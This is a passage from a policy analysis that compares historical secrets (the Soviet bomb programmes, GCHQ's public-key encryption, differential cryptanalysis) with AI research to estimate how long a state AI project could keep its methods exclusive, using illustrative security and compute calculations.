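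It is hard to say how much time the spies saved. Igor Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, couldn't tell his colleagues about the espionage, so he suggested promising ideas in meetings and let them do the research, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Holloway thinks the project would have been slower without the stolen information. Many Russian scientists say the spies saved a year at most, but Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, describes a bitter dispute in Russia over whether scientists or spies deserved the credit.

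Uranium was a bigger obstacle for the Soviet Union than the bomb's design. Gordin reports in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that an Allied trust had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known supply. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get its own. Kurchatov estimated that a hundred tons of uranium oxide found in Germany saved a year on the first Soviet experimental reactor, and in 1946 the Soviets discovered large deposits in the part of Germany they occupied. By 1951 the Soviet project involved more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

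Stalin made the bomb a crash programme only after Hiroshima, and his scientists tested one four years later. Even with a stolen design, they took slightly longer than the American Manhattan Project, which had taken three and a half years. Gordin notes that no country has since built its first bomb faster than the Americans did. The Soviet Union needed most of those four years to find uranium and build an industry to process it.

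### General Groves and the value of an outline

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years to build an atomic bomb if it worked in complete secrecy. In 1946, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that it would need five more years. Gordin found that people with more access to secret information tended to predict longer delays. Groves knew about the uranium monopoly and had a low opinion of Soviet industry. He was right about what would slow the Soviet project, but he underestimated how much Stalin would sacrifice for it.

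Groves also disagreed with his critics about which information needed protection. Less than a week after Hiroshima, the US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how the Manhattan Project had made the bomb. Groves accepted its release because he thought the most valuable secrets were advanced technical details, which the report left out. He also thought a single approved account would show former employees and journalists what they could discuss. His critics argued that the general outline would save a rival the most time, since it showed how large the effort had been and which approaches were worth trying.

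Soviet managers used the report as a guide to separating uranium, a checklist of problems to solve and a textbook for thousands of new engineers. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), Gordin judged the critics more right than wrong. But spies had filled many of the gaps in the report, so we can't tell from the Soviet case how far the outline alone would have taken a rival. The o1 case fits the critics' view better, since OpenAI revealed only the general approach and DeepSeek still had a working version within ten weeks.

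### The hydrogen bomb: a secret idea

The hydrogen bomb is closer to an algorithmic secret, because both countries already had fissile material and mainly lacked the right idea. In the spring of 1951, Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam proposed putting an atomic bomb at one end of a heavy case and a capsule of fusion fuel at the other. Radiation from the first explosion would compress the capsule and ignite it. The United States tested this two-stage design on November 1, 1952. The earliest Soviet record of the idea is a memo that Zeldovich and Andrei Sakharov wrote in January 1954, and the Soviet Union tested its version on November 22, 1955.

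The tests were three years apart, and the ideas behind them were about two years and ten months apart. Each country took a little under two years to turn the idea into a test. Almost all of the lag therefore came from the time the Soviet scientists took to think of the design, whereas with the atomic bomb it came from the time they took to build it.

Historians have argued over whether Soviet physicists thought of the hydrogen bomb's "Third Idea" on their own. Bethe considered the American discovery partly accidental, and in 1990 Hirsch and Mathews asked in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists whether the Soviet Union had another source of information. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* found it suspicious that several Russian physicists had such a rare idea at once.

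Wellerstein and Geist make a better case for independent discovery. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a different bomb, the Sloika, with alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel. Its main weakness was that ordinary explosives couldn't compress it enough. Compressing it with an atomic bomb was a natural next step, and the 1954 memo shows what looks like a Sloika as the second stage. Declassified documents also show that Soviet scientists didn't know whether American bombs worked the same way. Wellerstein and Geist add that if spies had supplied the idea, the security services would probably have said so to discredit Sakharov after he became a dissident.

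Holloway reports that Fuchs had told the Soviet Union about compression by radiation, but that its scientists didn't see why it mattered. Teller and Ulam didn't either until 1951. Fuchs had also described Teller's earlier design, which American calculations had shown by 1950 to be unworkable. Soviet physicists kept working on a version of it until early 1954. The design's failure thus stayed secret for more than three years, and knowing about it might have saved them a good deal of work. Shlegeris thinks AI companies keep similar negative findings secret.

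### Public-key encryption: found twice

Cryptography offers a closer comparison with AI methods, because its secrets are often algorithms. Until the 1970s, cryptographers assumed that two people could communicate securely only if they already shared a secret key. Distributing keys was a constant problem for armed forces. James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, at first thought the problem obviously had no solution.

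Ellis changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report on secure speech. It proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, so the caller needed no secret. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls that once he had asked whether written messages could work in a similar way, he took a few minutes to prove that they could. His secret report of January 1970 set out the proof but no practical method.

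Clifford Cocks, who had recently joined GCHQ, found one in 1973. In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973), Cocks has the recipient choose two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and send out only their product, *N*. The sender turns a message, written as a number *C*, into

*D = C<sup>N</sup> mod N*

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after dividing by *N*. If *P* is 3 and *Q* is 5, *N* is 15 and the message 2 becomes 8. The recipient can reverse the calculation because they know *P* and *Q*. An eavesdropper would first have to find the factors of *N*, which is very hard if the primes are large enough.

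Cocks dated the note November 20, 1973. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described almost the same method, now called RSA, in a memo of April 4, 1977. GCHQ's lead was three years and four months. Its lead on the general idea was longer, almost six and a half years, because Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman first presented that idea publicly in June 1976.

Another GCHQ employee, Malcolm Williamson, had already found the key-exchange method that Diffie and Hellman published in November 1976. The method lets two people create a shared key over an open line. Williamson described a related scheme in January 1974 and thought of this simpler one some time later, but he didn't write it up until August 1976. GCHQ's lead on this method was at most two years and ten months.

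The agencies had little warning that outsiders would discover the technique. *Non-Secret Encryption*, Bomgardner's history for the US National Security Agency (NSA), says that in July 1976 Ellis thought Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their concept practical. Diffie and Hellman had a method a month later, and on October 15 an NSA official wrote that the technique was no longer a secret. GCHQ didn't acknowledge its work until December 1997, nearly 28 years after Ellis's report. The technique therefore stayed classified for more than twenty years after outsiders had discovered it.

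Outsiders also moved faster once they had the concept. GCHQ took 46 months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while academics got from Diffie and Hellman's first presentation to RSA in ten months. The academics' true figure is somewhat longer, because Diffie and Hellman must have had the idea before they presented it. But Ellis says his number theory was too weak to find a practical method, and secrecy limited the number of mathematicians who could help him. A secret programme may therefore develop its ideas slowly even if it keeps them from rivals.

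### Differential cryptanalysis: sixteen years

The longest-lived secret in this section was differential cryptanalysis, a method for attacking ciphers. IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for commercial use, and the US government adopted it in 1977. Coppersmith (1994) writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed DES to resist it.

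In this attack, the attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes the secret key into each message using an operation called XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Comparing the two messages inside the cipher cancels out the key and leaves only their difference. DES then passes the messages through lookup tables, which produce some differences more often than others. For one input difference, 8 of the 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference, far more than an even spread would give. By following the most likely differences through many rounds of the cipher, the attacker can work out parts of the key.

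IBM discussed publication with the NSA and kept the design rules for DES secret because they would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers. The cipher was public, and outsiders worked out several of the rules by studying it, but they did not publish the attack until 1990. The rules made DES stronger, though many people suspected that the secrecy hid a deliberate weakness.

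Several researchers then discovered the method at about the same time. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas in 1988, and Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened DES in 1989 without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, shortly before Biham and Shamir published *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, dated July 19, 1990. Their attack broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. It needed more than 10<sup>14</sup> messages chosen by the attacker to break the full sixteen rounds, so IBM's precautions had worked.

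### How the secrets ended

The table counts from the first American test of each weapon and from the first known internal date of each idea or algorithm.

| Method | First date | Date of rival or public version | Interval | How the secret ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | July 16, 1945 | August 29, 1949 | 4 years, 1 month | Spies supplied the design; uranium and industry took most of the time |
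| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, idea | Spring 1951 | January 1954 | About 2 years, 10 months | Probably independent discovery |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, test | November 1, 1952 | November 22, 1955 | 3 years | Soviet scientists built their own design |
| Public-key encryption, general idea | January 1970 | June 1976 | 6 years, 5 months | Independent discovery |
| Method later called RSA | November 20, 1973 | April 4, 1977 | 3 years, 4 months | Independent discovery |
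| Key exchange | After January 1974 | November 1976 | Under 2 years, 10 months | Independent discovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis | By 1974 | 1990 | About 16 years | Independent discovery |

The cryptographic intervals run until open publication, so they may overstate how long the methods stayed exclusive, because a foreign agency could have found them earlier and kept quiet. Robert Kibler, an NSA mathematician, acknowledged this possibility in 1979 when he wrote of ideas known "(as we suppose) only to us". But the NSA may also have known about differential cryptanalysis before IBM did, in which case it would have kept the method secret for longer.

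These cases are also a biased sample. Historians can study a secret only after a government releases the documents or someone else finds the method, so the longest-kept secrets may still be missing. Secrets that leaked within weeks are less likely to become famous. The cases show that an algorithm can stay secret for years, but not how long the secrecy usually lasts.

### Which conditions hold for AI research

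Few people were competing with GCHQ in the early 1970s. Bomgardner quotes an award nomination that credits Diffie with creating a whole new field of research. AI is much more crowded, and at least five companies released reasoning models within about four months of o1-preview. This competition is probably the strongest reason to expect AI secrets to be kept for less time. But a large field doesn't guarantee quick discovery. Many cryptanalysts attacked DES, yet thirteen years passed between its adoption and the publication of differential cryptanalysis.

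Researchers also need a reason to look. Ellis wrote that there had been no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible, yet he found his proof within minutes of asking the right question. Evidence that something is possible helps only if people believe it and can act on it. A British report that a uranium bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, but the Soviet Union did nothing with it at first. The German army was approaching the city, and Stalin's security chief suspected a trick. Hiroshima removed any doubt and made the bomb the country's top priority.

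AI researchers already know that larger models and more reinforcement learning can bring large gains, so they have good reason to keep pursuing both. A state project could still hide a success that nobody else expected. Such a discovery might stay secret as long as GCHQ's did, but an improvement to a method that everyone is already working on probably would not.

Some secret methods can be worked out from the finished product, but others can't. After the Soviet test of August 1953, Bethe and other American scientists studied the fallout and concluded within weeks that the bomb had a single stage. Soviet scientists learned nothing useful about the two-stage design from the first American test of it. AI methods also vary in how much the finished model reveals about them, from o1's visible reasoning to training tricks that leave no trace.

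Scarce materials delayed the Soviet atomic bomb more than secrecy did, and a shortage of compute can delay an AI developer in the same way. But uranium proved fairly plentiful once countries searched for it, whereas advanced chips have to be manufactured. The cryptographic methods needed no scarce materials, so a few academics could find them. AI methods fall in between, because only some of them take many chips to test.

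The bomb also depended less on new science than AI does. Martin and Halina note in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019) that most of the necessary physics was already public in 1942, and that the government classified mainly the engineering. They thought AI lacked both settled principles and a clear goal. Developers have since found clear goals, such as solving problems whose answers a program can check, but they still can't reliably predict which new training methods will work. A state AI project and its rivals would therefore each have more ideas left to discover and hide than the Manhattan Project had.

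## What the lags imply for secrets inside a state project

Rivals have matched most commercial AI advances within months, while a few government secrets lasted for years. A state AI project would hide its work as governments do, but many companies would be looking for the same things. Nobody can measure how long its methods would stay exclusive, but simple calculations show which assumptions matter most. Even perfect security would keep a typical method exclusive for only a few extra months if rivals would rediscover it within a year, but security could help far more if rediscovery would take five years.

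### The calls for a state project

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that within a few years, algorithmic breakthroughs would matter more than a computing cluster 10 or 100 times larger. Better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, so a few years of undisclosed improvements would reduce it by a factor of ten or more. He also expected developers to run short of training text and then need a new method, perhaps based on reinforcement learning. A country without that method would be stuck however many chips it had.

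He thought secrets had mattered less before because companies had published nearly everything until a couple of years earlier. Now that the leading companies had stopped publishing, he expected a few American ones to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. Without better security, he expected China to obtain key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

OpenAI's o1 is the nearest thing to a test of this forecast. OpenAI kept its reinforcement learning method secret, yet DeepSeek had a working version within ten weeks. Several companies released similar models at about the same time, which suggests that much of the work was independent. Aschenbrenner could argue that the secret leaked, though nobody has shown that it did. This is only one case, however, and o1 took unusually little compute to match.

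Aschenbrenner thought companies could keep such secrets if they tried, because only dozens of people at each one need to know how a breakthrough works in detail. He compared them with quantitative trading firms, whose employees could give away their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation but rarely do. The comparison supports his view that companies can prevent leaks, but it doesn't show that they can keep rivals from discovering the same methods independently.

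In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. According to MeriTalk, this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The recommendation emphasised building AGI first rather than keeping methods secret. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI, focused on security and warned that American AI data centres were vulnerable to Chinese espionage and sabotage.

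Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, accepts that comparing AI with nuclear weapons draws attention to the danger of leaving huge decisions to one person, but thinks the comparison is misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that AI companies release general-purpose systems to the public, while no one releases nuclear weapons for others to use and improve. A state project would therefore have to keep its methods secret from rivals who could still learn from commercial products.

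Other critics expect rivals to rediscover secret methods quickly. Hendrycks thought that replication probably takes a few months once a company has the right idea, and Shlegeris doubts that the leading companies have much secret know-how. If they are right, a state project could prevent every leak and still quickly lose its lead in methods.

### What the US government had decided by December 2026

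In February 2025 the Trump administration's energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons notes, but by December 2026 the administration had not announced a programme to build frontier models itself. The closest thing to a national project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The government website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes it as an effort by 15 federal agencies, companies, universities and the national laboratories to use AI in science. By July 2026, agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects, as Stan reported in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (2026). Because its purpose is to apply AI, it doesn't need to keep the methods for building frontier models secret.

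On September 29, 2026, leading AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The vice president said the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The same day, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

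A few days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force. Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* describes a task force that coordinates federal policy and deals with companies and the public, so it is less than the state project its name suggests. Its four leaders include the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, so it might grow into something larger.

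Congress had not settled on a role for the government either. In October, Baird (2026) wrote in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that Congress and the president were far from consensus, and called for a bipartisan commission to propose solutions. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended in a joint report that the United States build an alternative to Chinese models and penalize those who illicitly extract capabilities from American ones. The committee also found that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight model, and publishing one would be close to the opposite of running a secret project.

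A government could have started a classified programme without telling anyone, though its hiring and chip purchases would be hard to hide.

### Why methods are harder to guard than weights

A developer can keep a model's weights on a few well-protected servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, mostly in security, to work out how such methods could be protected and what that would require. They found no strong link between an insight's value and how hard it is to steal. For example, the attention mechanism central to the transformer changed the field, but someone could have leaked it in a phone call.

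They list 44 ways to steal an insight, including six they added to RAND's earlier work on weights. One is reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder, and another is learning secrets from former employees. The experts thought even amateurs could exploit former employees or exposed passwords. They worried most about people, including staff who let something slip at a conference or a party.

RAND's five security levels correspond to five kinds of attacker. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

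| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Software that detects intrusions |
| 2 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal group or disloyal employee | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour |
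| 4 | Leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, strict travel rules, shielded rooms |
| 5 | Most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | No remote work, staff limited to one compartment, possibly living on site |

A disloyal employee counts as a level 3 threat despite having far less money than a criminal group, because they already have access. RAND describes level 5 more cautiously than the other levels, as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, so even a project that met the standard could not count on perfect security.

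The main defence from level 2 up is compartmentalisation, dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. She needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read.

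At level 3, someone cleared to see the recipe writes Dr. Chen a summary that leaves out the techniques, and the system logs the transfer. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through an administrative office, two researchers write the summary, and a security officer reviews it. Staff then carry it to her compartment on removable media under a two-person rule. An attacker who stole everything in her compartment would still not have the recipe, but the project also loses any improvements she might have suggested if she had seen it.

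### What the top levels would cost research

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the constraints at level 3, and think levels 4 and 5 would probably reshape how an organisation works. Level 5 would be especially hard for AI research because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. RAND doesn't estimate how much slower the work would go. The experts largely agreed that strong security against the most capable states was necessary and would be expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth it in particular cases.

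Recruitment could be a bigger problem than daily friction. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) notes that a standard government background check can take months or years, and that by some measures nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. RAND's level 5 would limit the most sensitive insights to people with clearance from a single country. The policy analyst Dean Ball told AI Frontiers that engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead.

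Sella Nevo, who led RAND's earlier report on weights and worked on the new one, told AI Frontiers that the strictest rules would affect only small groups, since most of a laboratory's work doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. This is less reassuring for methods, because the people developing a training method have to know it, whereas people can use a model without being able to copy it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that many techniques have to reach engineers and other staff before anyone can use them. If the dozens of people Aschenbrenner mentions are enough, the burden might be modest. If hundreds need the details, a project would have to accept either more risk of leaks or much slower work.

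Aschenbrenner argues that a country can accept the slowdown from tighter security if all its companies slow down together, though one company couldn't do so alone. In his example, keeping research at 90% of full speed is better than letting rivals have everything at once. That is right if the alternative is immediate theft, but the choice is harder if some methods leak, rivals find others for themselves, and security slows the project by an unknown amount.

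### How much longer perfect security would keep a secret

Suppose, purely for illustration, that leaks alone would end a secret after 24 months on average and that rediscovery alone would end it after 12. Suppose also that the chance of each stays the same every month and that neither affects the other. Leaks then end secrets at a rate of 1/24 a month and rediscovery at 1/12, which add up to 1/8. The general formula is

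*expected life = 1 / (1/L + 1/R)*

where *L* is the average time to a leak and *R* the average time to rediscovery. Here the expected life is 8 months. Perfect security removes the leaks and raises it to 12, a gain of only four months, because rediscovery was already ending two-thirds of the secrets.

The next table shows how much the answer depends on the two starting figures, all of them illustrative.

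| Average time to leak | Average time to rediscovery | Expected life | Expected life with perfect security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 12 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 12 months | 2.4 months | 12 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 24 months | 60 months | 17 months | 60 months |

If a secret leaks after three months, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's view of the companies, perfect security makes it last five times as long. If rediscovery takes five years, as with some of GCHQ's work, perfect security makes a secret last three and a half times as long. In general, perfect security multiplies a secret's expected life by 1 + *R*/*L*, so it helps most when leaks are fast compared with rediscovery.

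The AI record gives a little guidance on rediscovery. Cottier guessed that rediscovering GPT-3 would have taken about six months if OpenAI had kept quiet. OpenAI's o1 method stayed exclusive for roughly ten to twelve months, but OpenAI's announcement helped to end that period. A silent project might keep a method secret for longer. If silence doubled the time to rediscovery from 12 months to 24, then silence without better security would add four months to an ordinary secret's life. Silence and perfect security together would add 16 months.

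Leaks can also speed up rediscovery, because even a rumour of success can prompt a rival to start looking. Preventing leaks would therefore slow rediscovery too, making the gain larger than four months. But rivals may become more likely to rediscover a method as they get better base models and more chips, which would make a secret less likely to last for years.

Rediscovery also depends on how many capable teams remain outside the project. If six developers working independently would each need 72 months on average to find a method, the first would find it after about 12 months. If the project absorbed three of them, that would double to about 24 months. If a government left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google outside its project, they would probably find many of its methods and sell products built with them.

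A few very valuable secrets can also last much longer than average. If the risks are constant, about 5% of secrets would survive for two years with an expected life of 8 months, and about 14% with an expected life of 12 months. If one of these surviving secrets were a major breakthrough, it could be worth more than all the other secrets combined.

### What a lead is worth in compute

One can compare a lead in methods with a lead in chips by asking how much extra compute a rival would need to make up for worse algorithms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate, based on language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. Using data that run to March 2025, Mertens and colleagues estimated a 7.5-fold saving in under two years, which is a similar rate of one halving every 8.3 months or less.

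At the eight-month rate, the advantage from a lead in methods is

*compute advantage = 2<sup>months of lead / 8</sup>*

A seven-month lead in methods is worth about 1.8 times as much compute. Making up for a tenfold shortage of compute would take a lead of about 27 months. The hundredfold advantage Aschenbrenner estimates would take about 53 months. That fits his expectation that American companies would be years ahead, but a secret that lasts 8 to 12 months is worth only two to three times as much compute.

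A single insight can save as much compute as a year of average progress. The Chinchilla rule cut the compute needed roughly threefold, which equals nearly 13 months of progress at the eight-month halving rate. But most of the innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested saved less than half of the compute, or less than eight months of progress.

These conversions apply only to a lead in methods, because a lead in finished models also reflects growth in compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give growth rates of roughly threefold a year for algorithms and fivefold for training compute, or about fifteenfold together. At that rate, a model seven months ahead was trained with the equivalent of nearly five times as much compute, and a tenfold gap closes in about ten months. Treating a seven-month lag between released models as a seven-month lead in methods therefore overestimates how much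 secrecy protects.

A state project could also gain compute by merging companies. Merging three equal companies and using all their chips for one programme would give it three times the compute each had before. This increase is equivalent to about 13 months of algorithmic progress, more than perfect security adds in most of the illustrative cases above. But the merger would not give the country more chips, and it would leave fewer teams trying different ideas.

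### When slower research cancels the gain

Security slows research every month, while the lead it adds may be a one-time gain. Suppose that secrecy adds seven months to a project's lead but slows its research by 20%. Each month, the project makes 0.8 months of progress and loses 0.2 months to rivals who keep their old pace. The extra seven months are gone after 7 / 0.2 = 35 months, and from then on the project is worse off than if it had worked openly.

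| Lead added by secrecy | Research 10% slower | Research 20% slower | Research 40% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 40 months | 20 months | 10 months |
| 7 months | 70 months | 35 months | About 18 months |
| 12 months | 120 months | 60 months | 30 months |

At Aschenbrenner's 90% speed, a 10% slowdown, the seven-month gain would last almost six years, nearly as long as the whole period from GPT-3 to Kimi K3. At a 40% slowdown, it would last a year and a half. Nobody has measured the slowdown, so choosing between these columns is largely guesswork. GCHQ's slow progress from the idea of public-key encryption to a working method gives some reason to worry that the slowdown could be large.

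The calculation is too pessimistic if secrecy also slows rivals. If losing some of the project's ideas slows their research by 10%, the project loses only 0.1 months of lead each month, and the gain lasts 70 months instead of 35. If rivals slow by 20% or more, the project keeps its extra lead for as long as those conditions hold. The case for secrecy therefore depends heavily on how much rivals now learn from the leader, which is also the main point of disagreement about distillation.

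A government could lose less progress by applying the strictest rules late. One year at a 20% slowdown would lose 2.4 months of progress, leaving most of a seven-month gain. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that secure buildings, staff vetting and checks on suppliers can take years to set up. Aschenbrenner also thinks an emergency crackdown would disrupt research more than gradual preparation would. A sensible plan might be to build the facilities early but move most of the work into them only when it becomes important enough.

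### How short-lived secrets can sustain a lead

A project doesn't need any one secret to last if it keeps finding new ones. Suppose it finds one improvement a month, each reduces the compute needed for a given result by about 8%, and each stays exclusive for eight months on average. The project then has about eight secrets at any time, because it finds new ones as rivals learn the old ones. Eight such improvements together roughly halve the compute needed, which gives the project a steady twofold compute advantage.

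If security were perfect and each secret lasted 12 months, the project would have about 12 secrets at a time, equivalent to having 2.8 times as much compute. If secrecy slowed research by 20%, the project would have between nine and ten, equivalent to about 2.3 times as much compute, which is still more than the twofold advantage of a faster project with leaks. Secrecy would leave the project worse off only if it slowed research by more than a third.

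This result is more favourable to secrecy than the 35-month calculation because it assumes that rivals find each method only after the project has found it. A slower project therefore gives them fewer methods to catch up with. But rivals who work independently would find some methods first, and a slow project would miss more of them each year.

Rivals can also keep secrets. If they find half as many improvements as the project and keep them for just as long, the project's net advantage falls from 2 times to about 1.4 times. If they find as many, the advantage disappears. Secrecy therefore protects a lead only while the project makes discoveries faster than its rivals, and secrecy doesn't speed up discovery.

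### If AI speeds up the research

A lead of the same length could matter much more if AI systems did most of the research. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner worries most about China stealing an AI system that can do AI research just before an intelligence explosion, when such systems would improve each other very quickly. China could run the stolen system at once, which would erase the American lead. He thinks even a few months' lead at that point could bring a decisive military advantage.

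Suppose rivals take seven months to find or copy each advance, and the project's research becomes three times as fast. In those seven months, the project would make as much progress as it used to make in 21. Its lead in methods would then be worth about 6 times as much compute, instead of 1.8 times. At that speed, a few extra months of secrecy would be valuable even if no secret lasted long.

Rivals would have AI researchers too, so they would rediscover methods sooner and build on them faster. The table keeps the seven-month starting point and the eight-month halving time, and changes only the speed of research on each side.

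| Project's research speed | Rivals' research speed | Time rivals need to match an advance | Value of the lead in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 7 months | 1.8 times |
| 3 times normal | Normal | 7 months | 6.2 times |
| 3 times normal | 1.5 times normal | 4.7 months | 3.4 times |
| 3 times normal | 3 times normal | 2.3 months | 1.8 times |

If both sides speed up equally, the compute value of the lead doesn't change. Secrecy becomes more valuable only if the project speeds up more than its rivals do. It might, because a project with more chips could run more AI researchers and test more of their ideas. It could also keep its best research model for itself. But rivals could use available commercial or open-weight models, which might not be far behind.

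The lead gets shorter in calendar time even when the compute value stays the same. In the last row, rivals match each advance in 2.3 months instead of seven. A project that wanted its lead mainly as time to make powerful systems safe would lose two-thirds of that time, unless AI also sped up the safety work. It would have little more than the one or two months that Aschenbrenner considered no margin at all.
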